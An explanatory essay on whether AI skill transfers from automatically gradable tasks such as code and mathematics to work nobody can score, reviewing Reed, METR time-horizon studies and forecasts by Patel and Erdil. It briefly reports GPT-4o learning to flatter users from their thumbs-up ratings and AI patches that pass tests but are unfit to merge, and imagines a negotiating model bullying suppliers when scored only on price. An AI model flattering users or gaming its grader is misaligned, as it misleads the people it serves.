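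Toner points out that a question can have a definite answer and still be hard to grade. A proposed way of making a chemical either works or doesn't, but finding out takes an experiment. A request for a poem that meets certain constraints has no single right answer, but checking the constraints is easy.

There were already some signs that skills carried over. Researchers had found that adding code to a model's pre-training text improved its performance on logical problems that involved no code. Reasoning models, which had practised mostly on mathematics and code, had learned to break a problem into parts and to notice a mistake, go back and try again. Both habits are useful in almost any kind of work. OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, was harder to interpret, because outsiders could not tell whether its training on browsing tasks had needed a huge number of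 automatically graded ones or only a few.

Toner guessed that developers would find automatic graders for a small proportion of the work they wanted AI to do. Toner also guessed that models would then need only perhaps hundreds or thousands of hand-picked examples to become excellent in each of many other areas. Toner did not know whether an area would be as broad as "be a personal assistant" or as narrow as "book a flight". At 1,000 examples per area and $100 per example, 50 broad areas would cost $5 million, and 50,000 narrow ones would cost $5 billion.

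Even if skill transferred completely, a model could still do better on gradable tasks by making several attempts and submitting one that passes a reliable check. A model that succeeds on 20% of its attempts has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, so with such a check it would succeed 89% of the time. If it had to choose among the ten by its own judgment, and that judgment were no better than chance, it would still succeed only 20% of the time.

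### Reed's argument from practice

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that even once AI can do all AI research, a company's systems could not surpass people at everything by improving themselves with little help from the outside world. Many people expect that they could. Reed warns readers that the essay is bombastic, but its argument is careful.

Reed starts from the claim that AI systems become good at what they practise. Their abilities are very uneven, which would be odd if training increased one general intelligence. Reed cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI labs. Mechanize says an engineer spends about a week on each environment, to fix a single failure seen in a leading model. Reed suggests that labs would not need to buy skills one at a time if practice in one area transferred widely.

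For most work, however, the material to practise on does not exist. Programmers leave their work on the internet, but other people mostly leave descriptions of theirs. A biography of a president describes a political career without recording the thousands of decisions that made it up. Reed compares training on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Better learning algorithms can't solve this, because a model needs examples to learn from, however much it learns from each one.

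Reed gives two reasons why simulation could not supply the missing experience. First, an isolated AI would have only its own tests to judge the simulation by, and tests can mislead. Maintainers reject about half of the AI-written patches that pass a standard coding test. The second reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Customers reveal whether they want a new product by buying it or not, so Reed argues that the relevant data do not exist before the product is on sale, and even a very intelligent simulator could not produce them.

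Reed concludes that the isolated AI would keep improving on its tests but fall short outside them. To become good at most things, AI would have to do them in the real world, which takes time, money and customers willing to share their data.

The weakest step in Reed's argument is from "no examples" to "no learning". A person who has negotiated a lease and a salary has some idea of how to negotiate with a supplier, even without having done it. Whether a model can use such related experience is the question at issue, so Reed can't assume that it doesn't. What the labs buy is weak evidence too. At $100 an hour, a week of an engineer's time costs $4,000. A lab might pay that to close the last small gap in a skill that millions of customers use, even if most of the skill had come from elsewhere.

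Reed also overstates how much people's preferences are hidden until they act. Customers who buy a new phone resemble customers who bought earlier phones. When Yang and colleagues left requirements out of prompts, models nearly always met about two-fifths of them anyway, because people's wishes are often predictable. Only real use reveals the preferences that can't be predicted, and their share surely differs between travel advice and national politics.

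One of Reed's own examples suggests the opposite. Claude can write good advice about the board game Dominion but is not great at playing it, even though a computer can simulate the game perfectly and identify the winner. Like GPT-6 Astra's defeats at chess, this weakness supports the claim that models need practice, but the practice would be easy to provide.

### Missing data and imprecise objectives

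Most of the essay is about missing data, although its title refers to Goodhart's law. A company might want an AI to negotiate with its suppliers but have no records of past negotiations. Even a flawless definition of a good deal would not help much, because the model would have no deals to apply it to. Another company might have 10,000 records but score each deal only by price. Its model would have plenty of training data, but might learn to bully suppliers until they stopped responding.

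The first company needs experience, while the second needs a better grader. Only the second has a problem of imprecision, though both have specified the task badly in the broad sense that counts data as part of a specification.

Releasing a model to the public helps with missing data more reliably than with a bad objective. Reed describes customers and profits as the signals that keep AI honest. OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users when it trained GPT-4o partly on their thumbs-up ratings, and the model learned to flatter them. Those users supplied the kind of data that an isolated lab lacks, but some of it rewarded the wrong behavior. Profit can also mislead, at least for a while, if customers buy something they later regret.

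### What time horizons measure

METR's measure of task length, known as the time horizon, comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). To find a model's horizon, METR fits a curve that can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. With a horizon of 27 hours and b = 0.86, the chance reaches 80% only for tasks of 5.4 hours or less. A 27-hour horizon therefore does not mean that anyone can hand the model three days' work and expect it back finished.

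The trend is more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error as large as the differences between individual people would shift every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times for METR's newest tasks are estimates.

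The same proportional increase in the length of tasks AI can complete is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models passed the 30-minute mark some time ago, so their recent progress is more impressive than the same proportional increase would have been earlier.

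Rising time horizons are evidence that skill transfers from shorter tasks to longer ones. Labs probably can't have models practise huge numbers of tasks that each take a person several days, so some of the skill at those tasks must come from practice on shorter ones. But the tasks used to measure horizons are still mostly software tasks whose results a program can check, so they provide little evidence about whether the skill extends to work that nobody can score.

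### Progress below the pass mark

METR's task of designing new AI evaluations is closer to such work, and models improved at it over a year, though none produced anything METR could use. It is hard to see how a lab could have graded practice at this task automatically, so the improvement probably came from something else. METR's results do not show whether it came from transfer from code, better pre-training, or a few hand-picked examples of research planning.

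Faisal notes that the set also includes few judgment tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on these tasks to remain hard to establish.

Models can improve for years without producing anything useful if the work has to meet many requirements at once. In one replication test, 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, tried to write the code for an experiment from the 2018 paper *AI Safety via Debate*. In it, a small network identifies a handwritten digit from only six of its pixels. Two players take turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, and both plan their moves by searching ahead.

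A correct program had to meet 14 requirements. The number met had been rising since GPT-3.5, but almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, so the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Some later failures were subtle. One program left out a minus sign on the liar's turns, which made it treat the opponents as partners.

Arithmetic alone can produce this pattern. If a model meets each of 14 requirements with the same probability, independently of the others, its chance of meeting all of them is that probability to the 14th power:

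| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 95% | 49% |
| 98% | 75% |

A user who sees only whether the program works would notice almost no improvement until the model met nearly every requirement. Models could also be getting better at research ideas and business plans with almost no improvement visible to users.

The test also suggests that whether a task is gradable depends partly on the model. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that a checker would have found little difference between them. Once models wrote partial solutions, the 14 requirements separated better attempts from worse ones, and a developer could have used those requirements to train a model. But this was a single coding task whose requirements could be written down. It can't show that research taste is improving in the same hidden way, or that anyone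 could write a similar list of requirements for it.

### Where skill has stayed put

Even within a single task, skill at the gradable part sometimes fails to carry over to the rest. In 2025, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from large open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but when METR reviewed the solutions as a maintainer would, it found none ready to merge. Those that passed the tests needed another 20 to 30 minutes of work on average, typically because they lacked documentation or tests of their own, or because the code was untidy.

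Labs had trained models heavily to make code pass tests, and far less to leave it in a good state. Claude could write documentation when asked, so it probably lacked the habit of doing so more than the ability. METR's later study of merge rates found a similar gap in newer models, though their code had improved by both measures.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which tests models on machine-learning problems without external tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this kind of setup. If that is right, even a modest change in working conditions can limit how well skills transfer. But the WeirdML data from before reasoning models cover only about a year, too little to rule out an acceleration.

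AI agents still perform unevenly on work inside AI companies. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a trained model. These results don't fit a simple rule that AI is good at whatever a program can grade, because a program can test whether inference code works and how fast it runs, while watching a training run for trouble seems to call for more judgment. However, the coding tasks may simply have been harder.

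Naam finds a starker contrast between benchmarks and work inside AI companies. He estimates that, at 80% reliability, AI can complete tasks about 9 minutes long inside Google and 16 minutes long inside OpenAI. He adds that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation from METR's chart did. One would expect the gap to widen if practice on gradable tasks helped less and less with real ones.

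It could also arise because employees change what they ask for. An engineer whose agent can now do the easy jobs will start giving it hard ones, so its success rate may barely change. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents are handling more complex tasks and succeeding more often. OpenAI says it now has the equivalent of a research intern, able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

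### Why Patel changed his mind and Erdil did not

Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

Mathematics was a large part of the reason. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later they had solved a Millennium Prize problem. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is little evidence that AI can ask deep questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the Millennium Prize problem without these abilities.

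Patel also argues that AI research suits current models better than mathematics does. Mathematicians settle conjectures only as a means to understanding. AI labs mostly want to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, and will use one that works even if nobody can explain it. Many advances in AI have come from combining known ideas. For example, researchers were using attention, the transformer's central mechanism, before the transformer appeared in 2017. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

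So Patel's forecast requires skill to carry over only from code and mathematics to AI research, which is partly gradable. The automated researchers would then have to find better ways for AI to learn everything else. Patel still grants, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are therefore less productive in ordinary jobs.

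Reed anticipated this route but doubts that it would work, arguing that an isolated lab could not tell which of two learning algorithms was better without a wide range of real problems to try them on. That seems too pessimistic. A lab could train with each algorithm on some fields and test the results on others, just as developers already hold back some data for testing. Human brains evolved without being tested on calculus, yet people can learn it. A more serious difficulty is that experiments in AI research are themselves an imperfect way to grade algorithms, since a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one.

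In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

They mainly disagree about whether better AI can keep speeding up AI research when the supply of computing power is fixed and the supply of real-world data is roughly fixed. Kokotajlo expects models' need for so much data to disappear as research accelerates. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to justify confidence that the feedback would continue for long. Davidson separates two claims that people often conflate: that AI will soon automate AI research, and that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. METR's assessment of Anthropic made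 Davidson much more confident in the first claim but only moderately more confident in the second.

Erdil does expect some skills to transfer. By the end of 2027, he expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and to control robots to do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

### Results that would change the odds

Reed's view would be hard to defend if a model did well at an unfamiliar job on its first day, as judged by the people who needed the work done. A fair test would be to take two copies of a model, give one much more practice on code and mathematics alone, and have both work for real clients who did not know which was which. If clients were much happier with the copy that had the extra practice, skill would be transferring without the data that Reed thinks essential. If they could not tell the copies apart, the case for wide transfer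 would look weak. No lab has published a test like this, though several could run one.

Patel's forecast would look worse if models still showed little improvement at designing evaluations or at ordinary office work a year or two after AI took over most of the research at a leading lab, even if their scores on gradable benchmarks rose. Erdil's longer timeline would be hard to defend if a lab's progress on both benchmarks and hard-to-score work kept accelerating while its supply of chips and outside data stayed about the same.

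Erdil's prediction about video games will be the easiest to check. Steam sells tens of thousands of games, far more than any lab is likely to have built practice environments for, so beating an arbitrary one would require a lot of transfer. Failure would suggest that skill transfers less well than even Erdil supposes. Success would be less informative about jobs like running a company, because players can usually see whether they have won a game.
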